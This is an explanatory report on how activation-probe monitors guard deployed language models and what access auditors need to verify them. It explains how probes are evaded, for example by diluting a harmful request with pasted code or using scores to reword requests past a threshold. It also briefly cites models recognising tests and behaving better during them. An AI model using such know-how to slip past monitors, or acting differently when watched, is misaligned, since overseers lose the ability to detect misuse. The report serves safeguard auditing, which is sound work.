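# What access to a model's activations outside auditors need to verify deployed AI safeguards

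## How providers monitor a model's internal activity

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The companies that build and run these models (providers) add safeguards to them. A safeguard is any measure intended to stop a model in public use from causing harm, such as helping someone make a nerve agent or break into a hospital's network. One safeguard is training the model to refuse such requests. Another is a monitor, a system that scores the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and flags whatever looks harmful.

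Commercial use of monitors that read a model's internal activity is fairly new. By January 2026, Google and Anthropic had both published accounts of monitors that score activations, the numbers a model computes while it handles a request. Users never see these numbers, and neither do most outside auditors. To check whether such a monitor works, an auditor needs some access that the public lacks. Providers have reason to be careful about granting it, since anyone who copies a model can run it without the safeguards.

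### From a request to a flag

A model consists mostly of weights, often billions of numbers that are set during training and stay the same from one request to the next. Software splits each request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which changes them using its own weights. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and the lists each layer outputs are the activations. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, so a request of 1,000 tokens produces 80,000 lists of activations.

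The lists look like noise to a human reader, but they contain a lot of information about the text. A probe is a small classifier that extracts one piece of that information, such as whether the text asks for help with a cyberattack.

Suppose a user asks for code that spreads by itself through a company's network. The provider's servers run the forward pass as usual. At one layer, often near the middle of the stack, the serving software copies the activations to the probe, which returns a score between 0 and 1. The software compares that score with a threshold set by the provider. The model answers as usual unless the score exceeds the threshold. In that case the monitor flags the exchange, and the provider's rules determine whether to refuse, cut the reply off, send the exchange to a slower and better monitor, or queue it for staff.

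The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight of its own, adds up the products, averages the sums over all the tokens, adds a constant (the bias) and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with a function called the sigmoid:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x_j$ is the list of activations for token $j$, $n$ is the number of tokens, $w$ is the list of probe weights and $b$ is the bias. In a toy case with one token, the activations are (1.0, 0.4, −0.2), the probe weights are (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) and the bias is −0.2. The products of the activations and weights are 0.8, −0.2 and −0.06, which add up to 0.54. Adding the bias gives 0.34, and the sigmoid of 0.34 is 0.58. The probe would flag this token at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.6.

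To find $w$ and $b$, engineers collect texts that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless, run them through the model, save the activations and choose the values that make the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The resulting probe works only for that model, so a new version, which has different activations, needs a new probe.

### Counting a monitor's mistakes

A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it fails to flag, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Raising the threshold for flagging lowers the false alarm rate but raises the miss rate. Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on the threshold, and they usually use the AUROC, the probability that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor.

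A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many of the cases it is meant to catch. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious damage. Their best design had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development data. On the test data, at a false alarm rate of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model they tried as a monitor caught 55%.

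Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful. A monitor that catches 43% of harmful requests and has a 1% false alarm rate would flag 43 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. No provider could refuse users on the basis of those flags. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that probes suit the first stage of a larger system, where a false alarm uses some computing and the user never notices it.

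An auditor's level of access determines which of these numbers they can reproduce. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some internal values, such as output probabilities, monitor scores or selected activations. White-box access lets the auditor read and change all internal values, even without a copy of the weights. Computing an AUROC requires the monitor's scores, so a black-box auditor cannot reproduce one. For particular claims, finer distinctions than these three levels matter.

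### Google's probes for Gemini

The fullest public account of a monitor of this kind comes from Google DeepMind. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect cyberattack requests among the inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to identify because an engineer checking her own code for security flaws asks for much the same things as an attacker.

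The main attraction of probes is their low running cost. Having a second language model read every request may double a provider's bill if that model is as capable as the first. A probe reuses activations that the forward pass has already produced and adds only its own arithmetic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer. A linear probe over every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate language model with 4 billion weights. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their own probes are more than 10,000 times cheaper than a language model doing the same job.

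They trained the probes on 3,175 short examples: 1,928 attacks, 1,206 harmless requests and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. They then tested the probes on other kinds of material, including harmful requests placed before, after or among whole repositories of harmless code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The plain linear probe missed 99% of the harmful requests in these code prompts.

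Averaging explains the failure. Suppose each token of a 20-token harmful request contributes +5 to the sum and each ordinary token contributes −1. On its own, the request averages 5 and is easily flagged. Inside 900,000 tokens of code, the average is almost exactly −1, which is the average for the code alone. Attackers can get this effect just by pasting in a codebase.

One remedy is to take the highest-scoring token and ignore the rest, which is the idea behind a design that the team calls MultiMax. Length then no longer dilutes the signal. It does, however, give a long harmless document hundreds of thousands of chances to produce one stray high score, and one probe that the team trained and ran this way raised false alarms on 7.8% of long benign prompts. The design that the team selected for further work sits between the two. It slides a window of ten tokens along the text, takes a weighted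 average inside each window and keeps the highest:

$$\max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is a learned measure of how much that token should count. A lone spike averages away, while a harmful sentence fills its window. The full probe runs ten such calculations side by side. The team also let AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, search through about 2,500 designs, and it arrived at something close to MultiMax by itself.

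The error rates below are percentages from Kramár and colleagues. "Attention" probes average over the whole text using learned token weights. "Rewritten attacks" are harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro turned into stories.

| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short requests | False alarms, long harmless code | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
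|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs too | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
| Selected probe (sliding window) | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1 | 1.7 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 27.6 | 2.53 |
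| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 2.04 |

Training on long inputs also solves the length problem, as the third row shows. But the activations of million-token prompts do not fit in the training machines' memory, and the workaround made training 22 times as expensive. The window design gets most of the benefit while training only on short examples.

The last column is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts 50, a miss counts 5 and a false alarm on a legitimate security question counts 2. The selected probe's 2.64% is therefore not its miss rate. The probe missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, perhaps because the training data included only 41 of them, and more than two fifths of the rewritten attacks. On a standard list of published jailbreaks, which are tricks of wording that get a model past its training, the probe missed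 2.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%.

The ranking of probes and language models also depends on how errors are weighted. In an earlier version of the analysis, the team gave a miss a weight of 1 instead of 5, which favours a stricter threshold. The sliding-window design then had false alarms on only 0.2% of ordinary requests, but it missed 16.7% of short attacks and 69.6% of rewritten ones. Its weighted error was 0.88%, lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 1.32%, but Gemini is ahead under the final weights. The paper describes the probes as better than language models in one place and comparable to them in another, and "comparable" is the safer reading.

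The best results came from using a probe and a language model together. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues propose, the probe clears requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and passes the rest to a language model to decide. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The share of requests that go to the language model is 8% in the main text but about 3% in an appendix, for what appears to be the same setting. The error bars for most of the settings overlap, so the saving in cost is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

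The team reports that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and cites work arguing that such a reduction may be impossible. Multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks still get through too often. The team tested only monitors of user messages, leaving the model's replies for later, and did not compare its probes with probes that use every layer.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

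Anthropic's system, described by Cunningham and colleagues, guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe over all the layers scores every exchange while the model is still writing its reply. If the score passes a threshold, a separate language model also examines the exchange, and the final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the language model 0.45. In testing, this combination did better than either alone or two language models together, because the probe and the language model make rather different mistakes.

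The team ran the system in shadow mode for a month from 1 December 2025, scoring real traffic without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries, or roughly one in 110 of those the probe forwarded. People Anthropic recruited to break the system spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on it. They found one serious weakness, but no single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

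That is good evidence, but a footnote qualifies it. An earlier version without the probe had also survived the recruits' efforts in this sense, and experts outside the programme then found universal methods that worked against it, using automated tools and considerable effort. The paper's results don't rule out the same outcome for the newer version.

A probe tests for one thing that somebody chose in advance. Anthropic has also built tools that don't require such a choice. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of a model together. One turns a list of activations into a passage of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the text must contain much of the information in the originals.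 During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic used the method to find cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without writing that it was doing so. Because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true or readable explanations, the team checked its findings by other methods.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic is going further in this direction because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which weakens any monitor that reads only text. He cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI's report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy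 monitors that inspect activations directly. One of his team's main lines of research is now monitoring for misbehaviour that models do not put into words.

OpenAI has disclosed less about its use of activations. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "layer 0" of a system that watches the company's internal traffic for misbehaving models. They are followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and human responders. The system covers OpenAI's own use of its models, so it is not evidence that probes also screen customers' requests. For customer traffic, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) refers to blocking safeguards and monitoring. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's arrangement for high-risk subjects as a fast classifier that detects the topic, followed by a check that takes more compute.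 This design does not require reading activations.

The same ambiguity affects claims by other developers. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, treats monitoring as one of five kinds of safeguard in use across frontier developers. Monitoring in that broad sense includes both a keyword filter on text and a probe that reads the model's activations at layer 40, so a provider that says it "monitors for misuse" could be using either or both.

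### What providers publish and what they keep back

Providers publish a fair amount about their methods. The Google and Anthropic papers give the formulas, the training recipe, the relative computing requirements and the error rates on the companies' own test sets. Fraser-Taliente's team released its code, along with trained translators for popular open models. An outsider can rebuild much of this on an open model, but cannot score even one request with the probe that guards Claude or Gemini, because the probe works only on the activations of those models.

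The published figures are also easier to interpret for false alarms than for misses. A provider can count how much traffic its monitor flags, but it cannot count the harmful requests that nobody noticed, so it estimates misses from test cases or a second monitor. Anthropic used a second monitor to evaluate one that does not probe activations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess each conversation for harm right after replying. They reported that it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false alarm rate of 1%. These rates measure agreement between two of Anthropic's own monitors, so they leave out misuse that both missed. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes many monitoring techniques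 as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

The largest gap concerns the systems in service. The main text of Anthropic's paper gives the weights that combine the two scores but not the threshold that sends an exchange to the second stage. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings "informed" the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini, but they do not identify the design Google deployed, its threshold, or the share of real traffic it monitors. The 3.0% miss rate on long attacks was measured on a research probe for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it may or may not hold for the deployed probe.

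## The claims an auditor has to check and the access each one needs

A typical provider's statement about its safeguards is short: our monitors detect dangerous requests. A sentence like that contains at least six claims, and some can be true while others are false:

1. A monitor exists.
2. It runs on all the traffic it should (coverage).
3. It detects dangerous requests at a stated miss rate and false alarm rate (accuracy).
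4. The version that someone tested is the version in use (identity).
5. Flags lead to action (response).
6. All this stays true after updates to the model (persistence).

An auditor who separates the claims to be checked can work out what to ask the provider for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also takes this approach.

Weaknesses in coverage, accuracy and response compound. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the harmful requests it sees, runs on 80% of traffic, and the provider acts on 75% of its flags. If harmful requests are spread evenly over the traffic, the provider acts on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 54% of them. The published miss rate would be 10%, but the provider would fail to act on 46% of harmful requests. Attackers who discovered the unmonitored fifth of the traffic would get even more requests through.

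The accuracy claim also has to name the kind of input, since Google's selected probe missed rewritten attacks far more often than long ones. Matching a probe's design and training data is not enough to establish its identity. Kramár and colleagues found that probes that share both can still differ considerably in accuracy, depending on the random values training starts from, so they trained many and chose among them. Someone who rebuilds a probe from the published recipe therefore gets a different probe with its own error rates.

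Tests of OpenAI's safeguards in 2025 show why the claims need separate checks. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found product configurations that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. That looks more like a gap in coverage than a monitor misclassifying content. OpenAI also switched off its system for banning accounts so that the testers could keep working. By the end of testing, finding a universal attack set off many flags, and OpenAI reasons that a real attacker would probably be banned before succeeding. That is plausible, but it depends on the response claim, which tests with banning switched off cannot support.

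### From a blocked request to the model's weights

Writers on audits usually describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they define the terms differently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts output probabilities and some activations as grey-box access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which covers investigations after an incident, a grey-box investigator has logs, prompts and configuration files but nothing from inside the model. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) reports that some people use "white-box" even when the auditor sees only a classifier's raw score before the sigmoid. An auditor whose contract promises "grey-box access" could therefore get only scores or only logs.

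It is safer for the contract to name the things themselves. For a monitor that reads activations, they form a ladder with eight rungs:

1. whether the system blocked or answered a request
2. the monitor's flag
3. its score
4. its threshold and probe weights
5. activations at the layer it reads
6. activations at all layers
7. the ability to change activations or take gradients
8. the model's weights

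**Whether a request is blocked or answered** shows an auditor that something stops dangerous requests, but not what stops them. A refusal could come from the model's training, a text filter or a probe, and a monitor that silently queues exchanges for staff leaves no trace at all. It helps a lot if the auditor can turn safety classifiers off, which Charnock and colleagues class as black-box access. If a request is answered with the monitor off and blocked with it on, the monitor made the difference. Without that ability, the auditor learns nothing that a customer couldn't, though customers can still learn a fair amount. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites work in which people extracted training data or trained imitations of a model through its ordinary interface.

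An auditor who sees only the monitor's flag, a yes or no for each request, can measure how often the monitor misses harmful requests and how often it flags harmless ones at the threshold in use. This requires no access to activations. The auditor writes, say, 1,000 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones, sends them, and counts the flags. If 30 of the harmful requests go unflagged, the miss rate is 3%, with a sampling error of about one percentage point either way. These rates apply only to the kinds of request the auditor thought of. To measure the miss rate on real traffic, people would have to label a sample of exchanges that the monitor did not flag. Revealing the flag also creates a risk, because an attacker who could see it would reword a request until the monitor stopped flagging it.

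An auditor who can see a classifier's scores can compute an AUROC, see what would happen at other thresholds, and tell a narrow miss (0.49 against a threshold of 0.5) from a wide one (0.02). Scores also speed up the search for weaknesses, because the tester can see from a drop from 0.9 to 0.8 that a rewording is bringing a request closer to passing. They would help an attacker for the same reason. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers direct access to classifier scores, along with details of the safeguards' design and the specific requests that its policy prohibits. OpenAI let UK AISI read the written reasoning of its monitor models, which can show why a monitor reached its verdict.

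**The threshold and probe weights** let the auditor check the rule that turns a score into a flag. The auditor can also keep a copy or a fingerprint of the file and compare it with a later one to see whether the probe has changed. The file is small. In Cunningham and colleagues' example of a 46-layer model, a linear probe over every layer has 188,416 weights, which take up less than a megabyte. An attacker would probably learn more from the threshold, which shows how far a score has to fall to avoid a flag, than from the probe weights, which are of little use without the model's activations.

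**Activations at the layer the monitor reads.** With less access than this, the auditor has to trust that the scores the provider reports came from the probe. With the activations and the probe weights, the auditor can recompute the scores. The auditor can also train a second probe on the same activations. If it catches attacks that the provider's probe misses, the activations contained information that the provider's probe failed to use.

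Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built translators that turn activations into readable text, so activations from real traffic need the same protection as users' messages. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also point out that providers seldom keep activations. In the 46-layer example, at two bytes per number, the activations for a 1,000-token request take up about 8 megabytes for one layer and 377 megabytes for all 46. An auditor who wants to recheck last month's flags will usually have to run the saved text through the model again, which works only if the provider still has the exact version used then.

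**Activations at all layers** let the auditor check whether the provider chose a good layer or whether the signs of an attack are clearer elsewhere. Anthropic's probe reads every layer, so an auditor needs this access just to recompute a score. The extra risk to the provider is mostly commercial. Someone with a layer's inputs and outputs for enough text can try to work out its weights, and Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients could help people recover parts of a model or even its weights.

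**Changing activations or taking gradients.** A gradient shows how much a score would move if each internal value changed slightly. An auditor can use it to look for the smallest change that would get a harmful request past the probe. This makes gradients the best tool on the ladder for estimating the worst case, but they are equally good for building attacks. Changing activations directly is often called steering. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need steering because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. When Anthropic weakened the internal representations linked to this recognition, some kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. Apollo Research is concerned with deceptive models, but steering could also matter for auditing a misuse monitor. If a model represents a test request differently from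 a real one, a probe might score the two differently, and the auditor could use steering to check.

**The model's weights.** A copy of the weights lets the auditor rerun everything without the provider's help or knowledge, and retrain the model to see whether the probe still works. The auditor doesn't need a copy for activations, gradients or steering, because an interface or a supervised visit can provide them while the weights stay on the provider's servers. If the copy is stolen, the thief has the whole model. A copy also can't confirm what the live service is running, because the provider may have deployed something else.

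### What no level of model access can settle

The table gives the lowest level of access that could let an auditor settle each claim. "None" means that no level of access to the model is enough, and the auditor needs logs, documents, interviews or other evidence about the running service.

| Claim | Lowest rung that could settle it | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor exists | The monitor's flag, or blocked-or-answered with an off switch | Probe weights and activations, to confirm that it reads activations |
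| Coverage | **None** | Traffic logs, routing settings, a list of exempt products and customers, interviews |
| Accuracy | The monitor's flag, on requests the auditor has labelled | A labelled sample of unflagged exchanges, for rates on real traffic |
| Identity | **None** | Deployment records, or a hardware-signed statement of what is running |
| Response | Blocked-or-answered for automatic refusals; **none** for bans and staff review | Case records, escalation logs, interviews |
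| Persistence | **None** | Records of changes, notice of updates, repeated tests |

An auditor with little access can still disprove some of these claims. To test coverage, they could send the same plainly dangerous request through the chat app, the API and every other public route, then ask the provider for the resulting flags. One missing flag would refute the claim that the monitor runs everywhere, but a full set would not prove it, because the auditor cannot send requests through a large customer's private arrangement or the provider's internal tools. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that some risks depend as much on procedures as on the model. Its examples include whether monitors cover all deployments and how a company responds to worrying behaviour.

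Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Their model-level audits test behaviour, including whether classifiers block harmful outputs. System-level audits test whether logging, monitoring and incident response work in live operation, and governance-level audits cover who has the authority to decide and to escalate. Most of the coverage and response claims fall under the system level, where Gomez and colleagues think IT and security auditors could do much of the work without being experts on AI models.

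Confirming that the public service runs the tested system is harder. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that providers can update a model without announcing it, which leaves outsiders unable to reproduce earlier results, and they list proof of the model version as an open problem. Comparing the public service with the tested system on a large set of requests can reveal a difference, but it could miss a changed threshold, which might affect only a few requests near the boundary.

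Persistence is a claim about the future, so even a perfect audit is only a starting point for verifying it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a certificate should state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how users reach the system, and should lapse or go back for review when one of them changes materially. There is no agreement yet on what counts as a material change. For a probe, a new model version clearly should count, and so should a change to the threshold, which takes one line in a settings file and leaves the model unchanged.

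### Two published scales of access

Charnock and colleagues set out the most detailed scheme for describing what an outside evaluator receives. It covers model access, model information and time. Model access ranges from none before release, through black-box and grey-box, to white-box. Model information includes training data, deployment settings, the company's own test results and its safety measures, and the company can disclose each in minimal, substantial or comprehensive form. Evaluators have often had a week or less. From these three factors, Charnock and colleagues build three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which they believe correspond to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

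Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how confident a reader can be in the conclusion. Their four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, cover the whole company as well as its models. Each level in the table includes the access of the lower levels on its scale.

| Level | Time | Access to the model | Access to safeguards and the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | At least 20 business days | Inputs and outputs, written reasoning, versions without safety training | On/off switch for safety classifiers; their design and error rates |
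| AL2 | At least 20 business days | Output probabilities, sampling controls, fine-tuning | Classifier responses |
| AL3 | More than 20 business days | Activations, gradients | Full access to classifiers; thresholds; safety datasets |
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Inputs and outputs, raw output scores, written reasoning | On/off switch; overview of safety measures; written statements |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box | Ability to remove and examine every safety measure; decision and incident records; staff interviews |
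| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box, for all models | Continuous monitoring; authority to examine any process |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Weights and deployment settings | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections |

In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, the auditor's access to safety classifiers increases along with access to the model. The auditor can switch the classifiers off at AL1, see their responses at AL2 and inspect them directly at AL3. The scheme is inconsistent about thresholds, because one table counts them as "substantial" information, which would fit AL2, while another lists them only at AL3. This matters for contracts that use the levels, since an auditor who has scores but no threshold cannot tell which exchanges the monitor would have flagged.

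The paper says the different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". Backdoors, hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input, are very hard to find from outside even for an evaluator who has all the training data. But the paper also says that richer information or deeper access can partly make up for limited time, since output probabilities give a more precise estimate from fewer samples. Goyal and colleagues found that resources could substitute for one another in some audit tasks but much less in others. These positions are compatible if substitutability depends on the task. Sending ten times as many requests will make an estimate of a miss rate more precise, much as better access would, but no number of requests can replace a log of the traffic that bypassed the monitor.

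### When the thing under test is a safeguard

Charnock and colleagues wrote their taxonomy for tests of dangerous capabilities, where the evaluator wants to know the worst that a model can do and safeguards mostly hinder the test. A safeguard audit can use a version without safety training as a tool, but its findings have to come from the protected system, in the configuration that users get. Anthropic gave government testers versions without safety training so that they could develop an attack on an unprotected model before adapting it to the defences, and measure how harmful a successful answer was.

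Probes also don't fit one of the taxonomy's categories. Charnock and colleagues define full access to a classifier as the ability to inspect and test it separately from the model. This definition works for a classifier that reads text, but a probe reads the model's activations. If a provider grants "full access to the classifier" but refuses access to activations, the auditor gets a file they cannot use. Access to the probe's scores is easier to arrange, because the provider can run the model and return one number.

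The taxonomy also has no entry for traffic logs or records of what staff did with flags. A capability test doesn't need them, because the worst a model can do doesn't depend on how many customers the monitor covers. In a safeguard audit, these logs and records are the main evidence for coverage and for much of the response claim.

At assurance level AAL-1, an auditor can confirm that a monitor exists and measure its errors, but relies on the company's statements for most other claims. At AAL-2, auditors compare the tested model with the deployed one, read escalation logs and interview staff, which gives them evidence on identity, response and part of coverage. They still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that the company isn't deceiving them. Auditors examine persistence seriously only at AAL-3, through continuous monitoring. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty,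 that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

On both scales, access to the model and access to the company rise together, but a safeguard audit may need very different amounts of each. An auditor would settle more of the six claims with scores, a threshold, complete traffic logs and a few frank interviews than with gradients at every layer and no logs. Charnock and colleagues allow for this, since they treat their taxonomy as a set of options and do not expect a company to give the same level of access in every category. A provider worried about its weights could therefore still give broad access to its records, though logs of real traffic carry their own privacy risk.

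## What testing from outside can and cannot show

Without the provider's help, an auditor can still open an ordinary account, send requests and record the responses. Specialists tend to regard this black-box evidence as weak, and it often is for checking a monitor, but it has strengths that deeper access lacks.

### What black-box tests do well

A request sent through the public app tests everything that affects the answer: hidden instructions, text filters, the model's refusal training, any probe, and the rules that act on the probe's score. An auditor who examined only the probe could find that it works well without learning that the app doesn't use it. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) similarly argue for auditing deployed systems because failures often come from the infrastructure around a model or from uses that nobody foresaw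 before release. They list academics, campaign groups and ordinary users as possible auditors with only black-box access. This is also the largest group, and its members can repeat one another's tests without the provider's agreement.

Black-box tests can disprove some claims. Suppose a provider states that its monitor misses at most 3% of one kind of harmful request, and that the product refuses whatever the monitor flags. Any such request that the product answers must then be one the monitor missed. If the product answers 20 out of 300, the monitor's miss rate on those requests is at least about 6.7%. Even allowing for sampling error, the provider's statement is almost certainly wrong.

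Testers can compare how much effort it takes to get past each system's safeguards, even if every system eventually fails. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's testers found some way past the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Government testers have sometimes had more access than the public, so this evidence may not be purely black-box.

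A test that finds no failures is informative too. If each attempt gets through with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that none of 300 gets through is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

If 300 attempts produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

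The bound applies only to the kind of input the auditor sampled, so a clean run on plainly worded requests would be a poor guide to how a safeguard handles the rewritten ones that Google's selected probe so often missed. The attempts also have to be independent, and 300 rewordings of a single request are closer to one attempt than to 300. Even a 1% success rate is worrying if attackers can keep trying, because someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

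### Which safeguard stopped the request?

Providers stack safeguards, and an outsider sees only their combined effect. Suppose refusal training stops 90% of harmful requests, a text filter stops 80% and a probe stops 50%, each independently of the others. The share that gets through is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1%, so the system stops 99%. If the probe fails completely, 2% get through and the system still stops 98%.

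| Situation | Refusal training stops | Text filter stops | Probe stops | System stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 90% | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| Dead probe | 90% | 80% | 0% | 98% |
| Working probe, weaker refusal training | 80% | 80% | 50% | 98% |
| Dead probe, stronger refusal training | 95% | 80% | 0% | 99% |

Telling a 1% failure rate from a 2% one takes a lot of requests. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each condition is about

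$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.01(0.99)+0.02(0.98)\big]}{(0.02-0.01)^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

Real safeguards are unlikely to be independent, which increases the number of requests an auditor needs. A request subtle enough to get past the model's refusal training may also get past the probe. If the probe stopped only 20% of the requests that reached it, the system would fail on 1.6% of requests with the probe and 2% without it, and the auditor would need about 17,300 requests in each condition to detect the difference.

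An auditor with a budget could send that many requests. The harder problem is that outsiders can't compare results with and without the probe, because the public product comes in only one version and they can't remove the probe from it. As the table shows, a 98% result is consistent with either a probe that doesn't work or a working probe combined with weaker refusal training. Sending more requests would only measure the 98% more precisely. Only the provider could solve this, by giving the auditor a way to turn the probe off.

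Some monitors don't affect the model's answer because they only queue exchanges for staff or run in shadow mode, as Anthropic's did for a month. A probe also adds so little computation that it would be hard to detect from response times. A later ban on the account would show that a person or system had acted, but not what prompted the action.

### Providers that recognise the auditor

Volkswagen's cars ran software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the scandal as a warning about tests that a company can anticipate. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example, from a 2025 Reuters report. Japanese regulators searched for scams in Meta's public library of the advertisements on its platforms. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they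 used, ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads it found. The regulators' searches then made the platforms look cleaner than they were.

An AI provider could do something similar by giving a known auditor's account a stricter threshold. There is no evidence in these sources that any provider has done so with a misuse monitor. It would take very little, though. Godinot and colleagues study an auditor who sends $n$ cases to a yes-or-no classifier and checks whether two groups of people get "yes" at similar rates. If the true gap $d$ is larger than the permitted gap $\varepsilon$, a cheating provider has to change at least

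$$m = \big\lceil (|d| - \varepsilon)\, n_{\min} \big\rceil$$

answers to pass, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group. With 400 cases split evenly and a gap 0.01 over the limit, that is two answers. A monitor audit has the same weakness: if the limit is 10 misses in 400 and the monitor makes 12, two altered results are enough.

The auditor can plant canaries, cases whose true answers they already know, for example because they put the same question to the public service through an ordinary account. With $k$ canaries, the chance of catching a provider that changes $m$ answers is

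$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{q\,m}{n}\right)^{k}$$

where $q$ is the probability that the provider cannot tell a canary from the other cases. Even if the canaries are perfectly disguised, 20 of them would catch two changed answers in 400 only about 10% of the time. They work much better against a provider that moves the auditor's whole account to a stricter monitor, because that would change many answers at once.

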